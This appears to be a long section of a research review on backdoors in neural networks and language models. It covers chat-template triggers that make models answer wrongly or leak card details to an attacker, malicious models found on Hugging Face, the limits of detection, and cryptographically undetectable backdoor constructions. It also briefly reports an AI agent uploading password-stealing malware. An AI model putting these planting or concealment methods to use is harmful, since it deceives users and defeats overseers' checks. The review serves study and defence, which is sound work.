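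*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* reports tests of altered chat templates on 18 language models. When a question included the words "please answer precisely", the template added an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers, and average accuracy fell from 90% to 15%. Without the phrase, the altered template produces exactly the same text as the original. In another experiment, a web-browsing agent sent the user's card details to the attacker's server in all four trials in which it reached a checkout page, then completed the purchase as usual. The researchers also uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face, whose scans raised no warning, and later removed the models. *BadTemplate* (2026) demonstrates the same kind of attack.

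Unlike weights, a template is readable, so a user can compare it with the one the original developer published and see any added lines. But organisations often customise templates for good reasons, so a difference isn't proof of an attack. Scanners can also look for suspicious patterns, but an attacker can disguise the code.

### Attacks found in public models

All the backdoors described so far were planted in laboratory demonstrations. There is less evidence of real attacks, and most of it concerns the files that accompany the weights.

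*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, November 2026) reports a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious repositories, with 2,428 downloads in total. Düzgün acknowledges that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, so the title overstates the finding.

Three of the five had what this field would call a backdoor. If the user's message contained a trigger phrase, the chat template inserted an instruction for any AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script. The other two had a Windows trojan (ordinary malware) at the end of the model file. Their templates made the model start every answer with a command that would unpack the trojan. There was no trigger, so anyone who used the model could see the command.

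KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), an article in the German trade press, confirmed part of this. By November 29, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but Ollama, another site that distributes models, still offered a file with the same hash as a file from one of them. The journalists checked the hash without downloading the model, so they didn't independently confirm what the file does.

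ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises another case, found by the security company JFrog. An AI agent had uploaded fake models that contained programs for stealing passwords and keys, rather than backdoors. Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. Attackers have also compromised software that developers use to build models. Clifford and colleagues cite a malicious component added to PyTorch, a widely used machine learning framework.

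None of these cases involved a backdoor in the weights, but that doesn't show that public models have none. Düzgün's scan looked for suspicious templates and extra bytes in the files, so it couldn't have found a weight backdoor. Attackers may prefer templates because they are easy to change, or people may just be finding the attacks that are easiest to see.

### What a clean test result covers

A blind detector has to work without information about which of these entry points the attacker used. A test designed for one of them can miss a backdoor inserted through another. The chat template may be malicious even if a scan of the weights finds nothing, and a quantized copy of a model may fail tests that the full-precision version passes. Clifford and colleagues argue that some backdoors can be reliably detected only at the stage where the attacker inserts them, but most of those stages are over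 by the time an end user gets the model.

It would help to test the model as it will run, after any fine-tuning and with the same template, number format, compiler and chip. The result would apply only to that combination. Nine number formats and five chips, as in two of the studies above, already make 45 combinations for a single model.

A user who tests the final form still doesn't know which inputs to try. A detector that searched for triggers directly could in principle cover many entry points, because the search wouldn't depend on how the backdoor got in. But unless its designers assumed something about what the trigger looks like, it would have to search a space that the attacker can make as large as *ImpNet*'s 2^300 patterns.

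## Can a backdoor be found with no assumption about it?

A user with unlimited computing power could try every possible input on a downloaded model, including all 2^300 of *ImpNet*'s patterns, and still not know whether the model has a backdoor. An enormous number of inputs would change the model's behaviour, and the user would have to decide whether somebody had planted any of them. Theoretical work from 2023 and 2024 suggests that nobody can decide this without assuming something about honest data or about the attacker.

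### Harmless triggers

In a 2026 LessWrong post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues say that a defence against arbitrary backdoors would raise many false alarms, because a model contains a near-infinite number of harmless behaviours that resemble backdoors. They give the example of typing "Respond Spanish:" before some text, which makes a language model answer in Spanish. This is mechanically much like a backdoor, because a feature of the input switches on behaviour that is otherwise absent, but it isn't malicious.

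A planted Latin trigger switches Gaperon-8B from English to French. Nobody who reads the Latin would expect that, whereas anyone who reads "Respond Spanish:" expects Spanish. A detector could use this difference if it had a standard for how a model should respond to each input. The weights don't provide one, because they determine only how the model actually responds.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that a defender has to know the attack objective (roughly, the payload). They limit this claim to backdoors that leave the model's abilities and ordinary behaviour intact, since a model that failed a regular audit would never go into use. Their second reason, that a good backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger appears, seems too strong. A backdoor in the weights is always there, and the auditing agent in *TrojanMaxxing* found edited weights without running the model. Hughes and colleagues could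 themselves easily tell that their backdoored models were odd, although recovering the triggers was hard. But a model can be odd without being backdoored, so the "Respond Spanish:" argument still holds.

### Clean models that look backdoored

For each of the first twelve rounds, TrojAI's evaluators took the best detector from each team that had a good enough one, and counted the clean models that at least half of these detectors misclassified as backdoored. The counts Reese and colleagues report add up to 126 of 1,730 clean models, or about 7%. The share was 14% in the first round, which used image classifiers, and also 14% in a round on models that predict whether a review is positive. It was 1% in the last image-classification round.

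The evaluators then compared the misjudged models with 10,000 random selections of clean models from the same round to find settings the misjudged models shared. In one round, the misjudged models tended to have had stronger adversarial training (training on inputs altered to fool the model), although the evaluators used such training to help detectors tell backdoors from adversarial examples. In the review round, half of the 36 misjudged models were trained on the same collection of Amazon grocery reviews, one of 11 collections used. Neither pattern appeared in every round.

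False alarms were common, but these counts don't establish that natural backdoors caused them. The models may have learned trigger-like shortcuts from the grocery reviews, or the detectors may have worked poorly on models trained on unusual data.

A second experiment looked directly for natural backdoors in the traffic-sign classifiers from the last image-classification round. The evaluators searched five times per model, on both clean and backdoored models, for patches that would make the model misread signs. Some searches rediscovered a planted trigger. Among the other patches, none of about the same size and position as the planted triggers worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost always. Bigger patches worked better. One that covered 48 by 48 pixels of the background, in an image 256 pixels wide, was large enough for the models to treat it as the main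 sign.

Reese and colleagues conclude from this experiment that natural weaknesses did not appear to distort the programme's scores. Yet in their closing chapter they list such weaknesses as a frequent cause of false positives. These statements are hard to reconcile, and the patch experiment can't show which is right, because it used a round in which most detectors had misjudged just one of 108 clean models. The experiment does suggest that detectors should ignore any patch that works less than 80% of the time, but using that rule means assuming that the attacker wants a reliable trigger.

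Natural backdoors don't have to be patches. Reese and colleagues imagine a model that has learned to associate football pitches with schools, and an adversary who disguises a military base by building a pitch on it. To look for real cases, the evaluators took a model trained on over a million satellite images and compared its error rates under different conditions. For military facilities, the error rate on pictures taken between 8 and 9 in the morning differed from the rate at other times by about 14 standard errors. They had tried many time windows and kept the most extreme, which exaggerates the result, but chance alone is very unlikely to produce a gap that large. They didn't test whether such a weakness sets off a detector.

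The programme has no comparable figures for large language models. Its study of "natural trojans" in these models measured their attention to planted trigger words, with one clean model for comparison, and didn't search for natural triggers. The evidence on text therefore comes from smaller models built for a single task.

### One data set, two histories

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that, without further information, a user cannot tell whether someone tampered with the training data. If so, narrowing the definition of "backdoor" to the effects of tampering, and ignoring everything the model picked up honestly, would not remove the need for an assumption.

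"Rethinking Backdoor Attacks" defines a feature as a function φ that returns 1 if an input has some property and 0 if it doesn't. For example, "contains cat ears" and "contains a yellow square" are both features. Every trigger therefore corresponds to a feature. The paper claims that, without knowledge of how honest data are distributed, a planted trigger is indistinguishable from a feature that was already there. It supports this with examples rather than a proof, but a small invented data set shows the logic.

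| Pictures | Number | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Cats without hats | 480 | Cat |
| Cats with hats | 20 | Cat |
| Dogs without hats | 500 | Dog |
| Dogs with hats | 0 | – |

A model trained on these 1,000 pictures may learn that a hat means "cat", and then call a dog in a hat a cat. The hats could be there because some cat owners like to dress up their pets, or because an attacker added them to 20 ordinary cat pictures with software good enough to leave no marks, and the files would be the same either way.

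Suppose a detector labels this data set poisoned with probability q. It is wrong with probability q in the first history, where the data set is clean, and with probability 1 − q in the second, where it is poisoned. These average to ½ for any q, so the detector does no better than a coin toss. A detector that examines only the trained model does no better, because the same data and training program produce the same weights in both histories, apart from random variation that has the same distribution in each.

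A user who knows how common a feature is in honest data can judge whether a file is suspicious. Suppose they know that about 1% of pets in honest photographs wear hats, cats and dogs alike. They would expect about five cats in hats among 500, and the chance of 20 or more is less than one in a million, so a file with 20 would be alarming. But if the pictures came from a website where 4% of the cats and none of the dogs wear hats, 20 is the expected number, and the same file would be ordinary.

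Khaddaj and colleagues carried out this attack on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats without changing the labels. Adding a hat to other pictures then made the trained model more likely to answer "cat". The hats were only somewhat realistic, so a careful inspector might have noticed them, but better editing software could make them more convincing. An attacker may not need to change the training data at all. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model answer "tennis ball", and earlier researchers found that antlers make models trained on another collection more likely to answer "deer".

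Some users may not care whether anyone planted a trigger-like feature, since an attacker could exploit it either way. They could reject any model in which such a feature is strong enough. This policy is reasonable, but it doesn't determine whether someone planted a backdoor, and it still needs a threshold. If the threshold is too low, the user will have to reject nearly every model.

### Assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature

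Khaddaj and colleagues accept that they have to assume something, and propose that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. They measure strength by how much one more example changes the model. Let g(k) be the model's average score on pictures with a certain feature when exactly k of its training pictures have that feature. The score is the margin by which the labelled class beats its closest rival. The strength of the feature at k is then

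s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

A rare dog breed is a strong feature because one more photograph of it quickly improves a model's answers on that breed, whereas one more photograph with grass in it makes little difference.

The argument for the assumption starts from the fact that a backdoor has to work. The trigger does nothing when the training data contains no poisoned pictures, so g(0) is low, and it works when the data contains all p of them, so g(p) is high and g must rise steeply somewhere in between. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's, and Khaddaj and colleagues see no reason why a defence should then pick out the attacker's.

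They tested this with eight attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. For each attack, they trained 100,000 models on random parts of the poisoned data, usually half of it, and estimated how much each training picture affected the model's score on every other. They then searched for the group of pictures that most raised one another's scores. If the backdoor is the strongest feature by a wide enough margin, and the estimates are accurate enough, the best group is provably the set of poisoned pictures. An exact search takes too long, so they used an approximate one and removed the 10% of pictures that looked most suspicious. In the first experiment, a model retrained on the remaining pictures classified 85.1% of triggered pictures correctly, up from 19.9%, while its accuracy on clean pictures fell by 1.6 percentage points.

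The assumption failed in one of the eight experiments, where the attacker had poisoned 5% of the pictures. A random half of the data still contained so many poisoned pictures that one more made no difference. The steep rise in g had already happened at a smaller k, so the measured strength was close to zero. The strength estimates therefore ranked poisoned above clean pictures with a ROC-AUC of only 0.61. Training on random 30% portions raised this to 0.99. Khaddaj and colleagues could see that something was wrong because they knew which pictures were poisoned, but a real defender would have no such warning.

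The method can clean a data set that is already suspected of being poisoned, but it isn't designed to decide whether the suspicion is justified, because every data set has a strongest feature, even an unpoisoned one. The method also needs the training data, so a downloader can't use it.

### Detection as a hypothesis test

The cats-in-hats example shows that one data set can defeat every detector, but such cases might be rare. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) give a mathematical version of the argument that covers whole families of data and attacks.

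Let P0 be the probability distribution of honest training examples, labels included, and Pb the distribution of the attacker's examples. There are two hypotheses about a training set of N examples:

- Clean: every example comes from P0.
- Backdoored: each example comes from Pb with probability γ, and from P0 otherwise.

An ordinary training program then turns the examples into weights. The detector receives the weights and some clean examples that the defender collected independently, and chooses between the hypotheses. It can flag a clean model (a false positive) or miss a backdoored one (a false negative). Pichler and colleagues define its risk as the average of the two error probabilities. Guessing at random and calling every model backdoored both have a risk of ½.

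A universal detector is designed without knowledge of the adversary. Pichler and colleagues therefore fix the detector first and then require its risk to be at most α for every allowed pair of P0 and Pb. They allow only attacks that change the data a great deal, with a total variation distance between P0 and Pb of at least 1 − β. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P0 and Pb assign to any one event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. With β = 0.001 the overlap is tiny, so subtle attacks can't be the reason a detector fails.

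They compare four detectors with increasing amounts of information:

| Who might be in this position | What the detector receives |
|---|---|
| A downloader | Weights and clean examples |
| Someone with the training data | Training data and clean examples |
| Someone who also knows all about honest data | Training data and P0 |
| Someone who also knows the attack | Training data, P0 and Pb |

Each detector can do everything the ones above it can. For example, someone with the training data can train the model, and someone who knows P0 can generate clean examples. The main theorem concerns the detector that knows P0 but not Pb, so it also applies to the downloader.

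If there are infinitely many possible examples and β is greater than 0, every such detector has a worst-case risk of ½. For any detector, some combination of honest data and attack reduces it to guessing. If the number of possible examples is a finite number K, a risk of α is achievable only if

N ≥ ½ ln(2α) + √(¼ (ln 2α)² + (βK − 1) ln(1/(2α))).

This formula doesn't include the number of clean examples the defender has, so collecting more doesn't change the limit. For large K, the required N grows roughly with the square root of βK. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, images in CIFAR-10's format would require at least 10^3697 training examples, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000. Of the eight data sets that Pichler and colleagues checked, only the smallest, which contains measurements of 150 iris flowers, meets its requirement of about 60 examples.

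### Why the theorem holds

The proof uses a secret list. Suppose honest examples come from K equally likely possibilities. The attacker picks L = βK of them at random and takes poisoned examples only from that list. The list covers a small fraction of the possibilities, so Pb is very different from P0. But to a detector without the list, each poisoned example looks like one more random pick from all K.

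The only clue is repetition, because a short list produces the same example twice sooner than a long one does. This is the birthday problem, in which people in a small group are unlikely to share a birthday. If N is small compared with the square root of L, there will probably be no repeats caused by the list, and the poisoned data will look just like honest data. Averaged over all possible lists, the detector's risk is at least

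½ exp(−N² / (L − N)),

and so at least one list produces a risk that high. Take a trillion possible examples and a list of a billion. With 1,000 training examples the risk is at least 0.4995, and with 10,000 it is at least 0.45. With 100,000 the formula no longer rules out much, because repeats have become likely.

When there are few possible examples, a detector with the training data can count how often each one occurs and compare the counts with P0. Pichler and colleagues prove that this works if N is large enough. For just ten possible examples, with 10% of the data poisoned, their guarantee of a risk of 0.1 requires about 26,500 training examples.

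The theorem doesn't show that detection is impossible in the smaller set of cases that involve only realistic photographs and working backdoors. In its proof, the honest data are completely uniform, so the labels have no connection to the inputs and there is no task to learn. The poisoned examples also don't need a trigger or a payload.

Pichler and colleagues partly address this with an example in which the attack does change the classifier. The data are points in a plane with two labels, and the detector projects the points onto a line and checks whether the result has the expected distribution. An attacker who knows the line can shift some of the points and flip their labels without changing the projection. With 150 points, about half of them poisoned, the classifier's decision boundary moved and the detector did not detect the attack (p = 0.24). The construction works for any line the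 detector might use. The example shows how an attacker can defeat one known family of detectors, which is a much weaker result than the theorem's claim but closer to what happens in practice.

Their definition of risk also gives false positives the same weight as missed backdoors. Pichler and colleagues complain that researchers test almost all defences only on backdoored models and don't report how often the defences wrongly flag clean ones. TrojAI is an exception, as about half of its models were clean. The omission is serious for people who download models, because most models are probably clean. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor and a detector wrongly flags 5% of clean models, scanning all 1,000 will produce about 50 false alarms and at most one correct detection.

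### How far the results reach

Both papers study attackers who tamper only with training data, while a downloader also has to worry about edited weights, altered architectures and malicious compilers. The impossibility results still apply to the downloader, because a detector guaranteed to catch every attacker must also catch those who only poison data.

However, these results do not show how hard the other attacks are to find. The two-histories argument depends on poisoned data that look exactly like honest data and therefore lead to the same weights. Someone who edits weights by hand may produce numbers that honest training would almost never produce. To prove that such an edit is undetectable, one must separately show that the edited weights look like trained ones. Cryptographers have made such arguments for some specially built networks and detectors with limited computing power, whereas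 the theorem of Pichler and colleagues holds however much computing power the detector has. Neither paper covers a backdoor in a chat template.

The encouraging results don't carry over in the same way to someone who downloads a model, because counting examples and looking for the strongest feature both require the training data.

### Detectors with stated assumptions

Pichler and colleagues call the design of universal detectors "an exercise in futility", but they point out that some published methods work in specific scenarios. They ask designers to make specific assumptions about the data or the attack, which in their framework means allowing fewer pairs of P0 and Pb. They prove that for some restricted sets of pairs, a detector with the training data and enough clean examples can do almost as well as one that knows the attack.

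A detector can fail because it relies on an assumption that nobody has noticed. In a 2024 TrojAI round on large language models, where every planted trigger worked more than 95% of the time, the best detectors from four teams each had a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0. The evaluators later tried the same detectors on 12 models selected for less reliable triggers, and the worst result fell to roughly chance. In an earlier round on question-answering models, a similar change lowered the typical score by less than 0.05. A detector's dependence on reliable triggers should therefore be measured for each kind of model.

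Hughes and colleagues assume that the defender knows the payload, which is what the attacker wants the model to do. The defender can read the weights but has no training data. A user who fears that a model will stop refusing harmful requests can look for that behaviour without assuming what the trigger looks like. If they find nothing, the model could still have a different backdoor, such as one that inserts advertisements.

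## Can a backdoor be made that no efficient test can find?

The theorem of Pichler and colleagues covers even detectors with unlimited computing power. Real detectors have to finish in a reasonable time, and an attacker can exploit that limit. Encryption relies on the same limit, because trying every possible key would reveal the message but take too long. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to neural networks and proves that an attacker can build certain backdoors that no efficient test can find, provided that some mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

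### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key to the model. It then sells customers advice on how to change a few minor details of an application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. The change can differ from one application to the next.

The definition starts from an honest training program, Train, which returns a classifier h with two possible answers, −1 and 1. A backdoor is a pair of programs:

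- Backdoor returns a classifier h̃ and a secret key.
- Activate takes an input x and the key, and returns an input x′ that is close to x but gets the opposite answer, so that h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if the classifiers that come out of Backdoor and Train are computationally indistinguishable, which means that every efficient test flags both kinds about equally often. Suppose a test A returns 1 when it judges a model to be backdoored. Its advantage is

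|Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]|,

which is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a coin toss. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that plays the role of key length. The advantage of every efficient test has to shrink faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other power of 1/n. An attacker who wants more safety can therefore choose a larger n, which costs the attacker little and the tester a great deal.

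The definition has a black-box and a white-box version, which differ in how much access the test has to the model. The white-box version is much harder for an attacker to satisfy.

### A signature check inside the model

The black-box result works for any classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues use a digital signature to trigger the backdoor. The attacker has a private key that produces signatures, and the model contains only the matching public key, which can check a signature but can't produce one. If the trigger were a password instead, anyone who read the weights could find the password and use it.

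The attacker treats each input as three parts: a message w, a single bit y and a space σ for a signature. In an image, these could be the least noticeable bits of the pixels. The backdoored model works as follows:

- If σ is a valid signature of (w, y), h̃ gives the answer that y specifies.
- Otherwise, h̃ gives the same answer as the original model h.

To use the backdoor, the attacker sets y to the answer they want, signs (w, y) with the private key and writes the signature into σ. If signatures are n bits long, this changes at most n + 1 bits of the input.

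The two models disagree only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so anyone who found such an input would have forged a signature. If forgery is infeasible, an efficient test that queries the models will almost always get the same answers from both, and so can't tell them apart. This proof assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, and most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

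Someone who reads the weights may still notice the backdoor, because the network contains the signature check and the public key. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide them in the main construction. They think an attacker could hide them in some cases, and describe signature checks that fit into four layers and look more like an ordinary network, but they have not proved that these checks would go unnoticed.

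Even with the full network, no efficient method can find an input on which the backdoored model's output differs from the original's, and seeing other people's triggered inputs doesn't help. Trigger inversion would therefore fail against this backdoor, even though it is a white-box method. To detect the backdoor, a user would have to recognise the signature check in the network, and even then they couldn't set the backdoor off.

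### Tampering only with the random numbers

For the white-box result, Goldwasser and colleagues had to restrict themselves to a simple kind of model, which uses a method called random Fourier features. It has one hidden layer and computes

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) ).

The honest program draws the vectors gᵢ from a normal distribution and never changes them. It trains only the output weights wᵢ.

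The attacker runs the same program on the same data, but first chooses a secret vector s and then draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·s is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input moves the angle inside every cosine by a whole number of turns plus half a turn. The half turn changes the sign of every cosine in the sum, so the answer changes sign too.

In every direction except s, the vectors gᵢ follow the usual bell curve. Along s they bunch into evenly spaced layers, which is why researchers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". Anyone who knows s can see the layers immediately. Detecting them without knowing s is a version of a problem called continuous learning with errors. That problem is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on the same lattice problems for encryption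 meant to withstand quantum computers.

The detector in this proof has the training program and the training data as well as the weights, which is far more than a downloader has. Even if the bank got a mathematical proof that the company had run the right program on the right data, it would still miss the backdoor unless it also checked where the random numbers came from.

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the attack with two standard Python libraries. Their statistical tests found no difference between clean and backdoored models. The work is mainly useful for showing that the attack doesn't need special cryptographic software. The tests add little, because they mostly used an approximation of the pancake distribution, and because finding no difference with a few tests can't confirm that every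 efficient test would find none.

The backdoor has two serious weaknesses as an attack. Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get s, then use s on any input. The more damaging weakness, described in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, is that someone without the key can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples against this model than the key provides. The proof that nobody can detect the backdoor still stands, but the key gives its owner no real power that other people lack.

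The proof also applies only to a very narrow class of models. Developers of ordinary networks start with random weights and then train all of them, and the proof doesn't cover what happens to the pancakes during that training. Goldwasser and colleagues give a second construction for networks with one hidden layer and a more common activation function, but it has the same restriction. They describe the work as a proof of concept.

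### Attempts to reach real networks

Later papers have tried to cover more realistic models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) allows any training method but adds a step after training. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) starts from ordinary pretrained image classifiers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* covers deep networks with a random first layer.

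| Construction | Models covered | What has to be hard | Tests on trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any, if the detector can only query | Reversing a one-way function | None |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | One hidden layer with random, untrained weights | Lattice problems | None in the original paper |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any, if honest developers also obfuscate theirs | Breaking obfuscation and reversing a one-way function | None |
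| Choudhary and colleagues | Image classifiers with noise added to their last layers | Finding a hidden direction in noise | Nine combinations of network and data set |
| *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Lattice problems | One small network for pictures of clothes |

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand the code. Kalavasis and colleagues use indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

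Goldwasser and colleagues considered obfuscating the model that contains the signature check, but the guarantee from obfuscation isn't strong enough by itself, and an obfuscated network would look nothing like a normal one. Kalavasis and colleagues solve the second problem by assuming that honest developers obfuscate their models too, to protect trade secrets and private training data. They then prove that an attacker can add a backdoor that nobody can detect from the weights and that other people can't copy from examples.

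The idea extends to language models. Text has no unimportant last digits to hold a signature, so the attacker hides it in the choice of words, using steganography (hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one).

Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and known methods of indistinguishability obfuscation are far too slow for real networks. The result also matters less to someone downloading a model today, because developers who publish weights don't obfuscate them in this way. A user who found an obfuscated network could refuse it for that reason alone. The result might matter more if obfuscation became fast enough for real networks and companies started using it to protect their models.

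### Hiding a backdoor in added noise

Choudhary and colleagues come closest to what people actually download. Their attack, from May 2026, takes a finished image classifier and changes only the fully connected layers at the end. Let w be one column of weights in such a layer. The attacker replaces some of the columns with

w + η + ξs,

where η is random noise in every entry, ξ is a random number and s is a secret direction with only a few non-zero entries. The attacker also designs a faint pattern that, when added to an image, pushes the input of these layers along s. The altered columns respond to s and pass the signal on to the next layer, until the last layer turns it into the attacker's chosen label.

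The proof compares this model with one that has the noise but no secret direction, where each altered column is w + η. Telling the two apart means deciding whether random data vary slightly more along some unknown sparse direction. This problem is called sparse PCA detection, and researchers have good reasons to think it's hard. The guarantee is weaker than the one for signatures. Any efficient test's advantage goes to zero as the layers get wider, but the theorem doesn't give a rate, so it gives no figure for a layer of a particular size.

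The paper's accuracy figures suggest that the sizes used were too small. Adding only the noise lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 0.2 percentage points. Adding the backdoor as well lowered it by 5.9 to 9.1 points on average in the two convolutional networks, depending on the data set. The defender in the paper's threat model has access to the data distribution and so could measure accuracy, an efficient test that would often have distinguished the backdoored models from those with only noise. The third network, a vision transformer, lost only 0.2 to 1.4 points, so an accuracy test would have worked much less well there.

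The attack success rate was 93–100% on one data set but averaged only 61–75% on traffic signs. Three published detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 across all the experiments. This isn't strong evidence of stealth, because the detectors also did badly on the clean models. One detector, Neural Cleanse, wrongly flagged 10–70% of the noise-only models, depending on the network and data set, with ten models in each group.

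The comparison is also open to the objection that people who publish models don't normally add random noise to the last few layers, so a detector shouldn't have to accept models that have it. Choudhary and colleagues answer that a pretrained model has no standard distribution of honest weights to serve as a reference, so they define a clean model by its behaviour. The noise hardly ever changes the model's answers and can't create a backdoor. Any sound detector must therefore accept the noisy model, and so must usually accept the backdoored one too.

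This is right if "sound" means never rejecting a model that behaves well, but a downloader only needs a detector that seldom rejects the models people publish. That detector could reject every model with this kind of noise with almost no false alarms. The theorem doesn't rule out such a detector, although nobody has shown that one would work.

### A secret that honest models also contain

The July 2026 construction in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* relies on a first layer that multiplies the input by a fixed random matrix A. The input is a list of n whole numbers, which the matrix reduces to a much shorter list of m numbers. Developers sometimes compress data this way because it roughly preserves the distances between inputs. The later layers can be trained freely, as long as they don't magnify small differences or shrink large ones too much.

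The attacker first picks a secret list z, in which every entry is +1 or −1, and then draws A so that Az is almost zero. For any input x,

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax,

so the later layers receive nearly the same numbers for x + z as for x, and the outputs are nearly the same. This is a different kind of backdoor from the yellow square on the stop sign. It makes the model almost blind to a particular change in the input, and doesn't let the attacker choose an answer. The researchers suggest that someone could use it to cause missed detections or false alarms in a sensitive system.

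A matrix drawn honestly at random almost certainly has lists like z as well. Nobody can find them, assuming the lattice problems are hard, and the attacker has one only because they chose it before drawing the matrix. The backdoored file therefore contains almost nothing unusual for a detector to find, and it is dangerous because the attacker knows z.

That is why this result, unlike the others, also covers detectors with unlimited computing power. The total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, and no test's advantage can exceed that distance. The proof needs the lattice assumption only to show that other people can't find an equally good secret. A backdoor's strength is defined here as how much closer together its owner can bring two outputs than an outsider can. This strength grows exponentially with n/m, whereas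 the 2022 backdoor scores below one on the same kind of comparison.

However, √(m/n) isn't negligible by the 2022 standard, and the researchers describe an efficient test that comes close to it. The test adds up the squares of the entries in A, because the total is slightly lower on average in a backdoored matrix. With n = 1,000,000 inputs and m = 100, √(m/n) is 1%, which is little use to a detector. In the network that the researchers trained on pictures of clothes, n was 784 and m was 256, so √(m/n) is 57% and the theorem guarantees very little. The researchers left calculating the actual distance to later work.

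They also tested how hard it is to find a competing secret, using matrices with 100 columns. The planted secret made Az about 10⁻¹⁰ in size, while the best of three search algorithms got no lower than 0.03. But these backdoors were stronger than the theorem allows, so its guarantee against unlimited computing power did not apply. The researchers think efficient tests would still fail.

Few downloaded models meet the conditions. Popular pretrained networks usually have a trained first layer. An ordinary ten-class classifier breaks the rule about later layers because it must reduce its results to ten numbers at the end. The researchers avoided this by training a network that outputs a long list of numbers describing each picture instead of a label.

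### Backdoors planted through data

An attacker who can only poison data can't use any of these constructions. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves this for attacks in which the secret rule affects the model only through the labels of the training examples. The rule decides whether an input counts as triggered, as the signature check does.

The argument is that if an attacker can teach a model a rule from examples, a defender can too. Suppose an attacker labels some inputs as triggered or not, trains a model on them, and gets a backdoor that works reliably on new inputs. A defender with the same number of labelled inputs can run the same training program and get a model that follows the rule about as well. So if a rule is too hard for the defender to learn from examples, the attacker can't teach it that way either. An attacker therefore can't teach a model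 to check signatures by showing it signed and unsigned inputs.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the payload was a fixed sentence. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the model had to multiply each of the 16 numbers by its own secret coefficient, add the results, and check whether the remainder after dividing by 1,024 was at least 512. The table gives the range of scores across the four models with 10,000 triggered training examples. Guessing would score 50%.

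| Rule | Backdoored model, training inputs | Backdoored model, new inputs | Defender's model, new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Hard | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

The models memorised many examples of the hard rule but didn't learn the rule. Both rules were secret, so secrecy alone didn't protect the easy one. The defender also did about as well as the attacker in three published attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as triggers.

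This result helps a defender who already has examples of triggered inputs, perhaps from an investigation after an attack, but a downloader has none. Kaneko says the result concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that poisoned data can look exactly like honest data.

In another experiment, the defender had to use an existing trigger-inversion method to find triggered inputs. The trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear in the text. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than when the labels came from the true rule. With three to eight, they needed roughly three times as many, and with ten they mostly failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples. But the search looked for inputs that would produce the attacker's exact sentence, so this defender knew the payload.

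The proof also doesn't apply if the attacker writes the weights, chooses the random numbers used in training, or uses the secret to optimise the training inputs. Kaneko cites 2024 work in which Draguns and colleagues put cryptographic circuits directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, so that nobody else could find the trigger. A downloader can rely on the proof only if they know that the attacker was limited to labels, and the file doesn't show this.

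### Does a downloaded model fit the definition?

These proofs rely mainly on the attacker's freedom to choose weights or random numbers. The user's lack of training data matters less, since the detector in the random-features proof has the data and still fails. Access matters a great deal, because the signature result applies to any classifier when the user can only query the model, but the proofs for users who have the weights cover much narrower classes of models.

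Those white-box proofs are hard to apply to a typical download because "undetectable" always means hard to distinguish from the output of some honest training program. For random Fourier features, the honest program draws the first layer from a bell curve, so everyone knows that layer's distribution. Nobody can write down the distribution of weights that honest training of a large language model produces. The user may not know which program the developer ran, and has only one sample of its output. No one has proved that a backdoor in such a model can be white-box undetectable in the 2022 sense, except by assuming that honest models are obfuscated.

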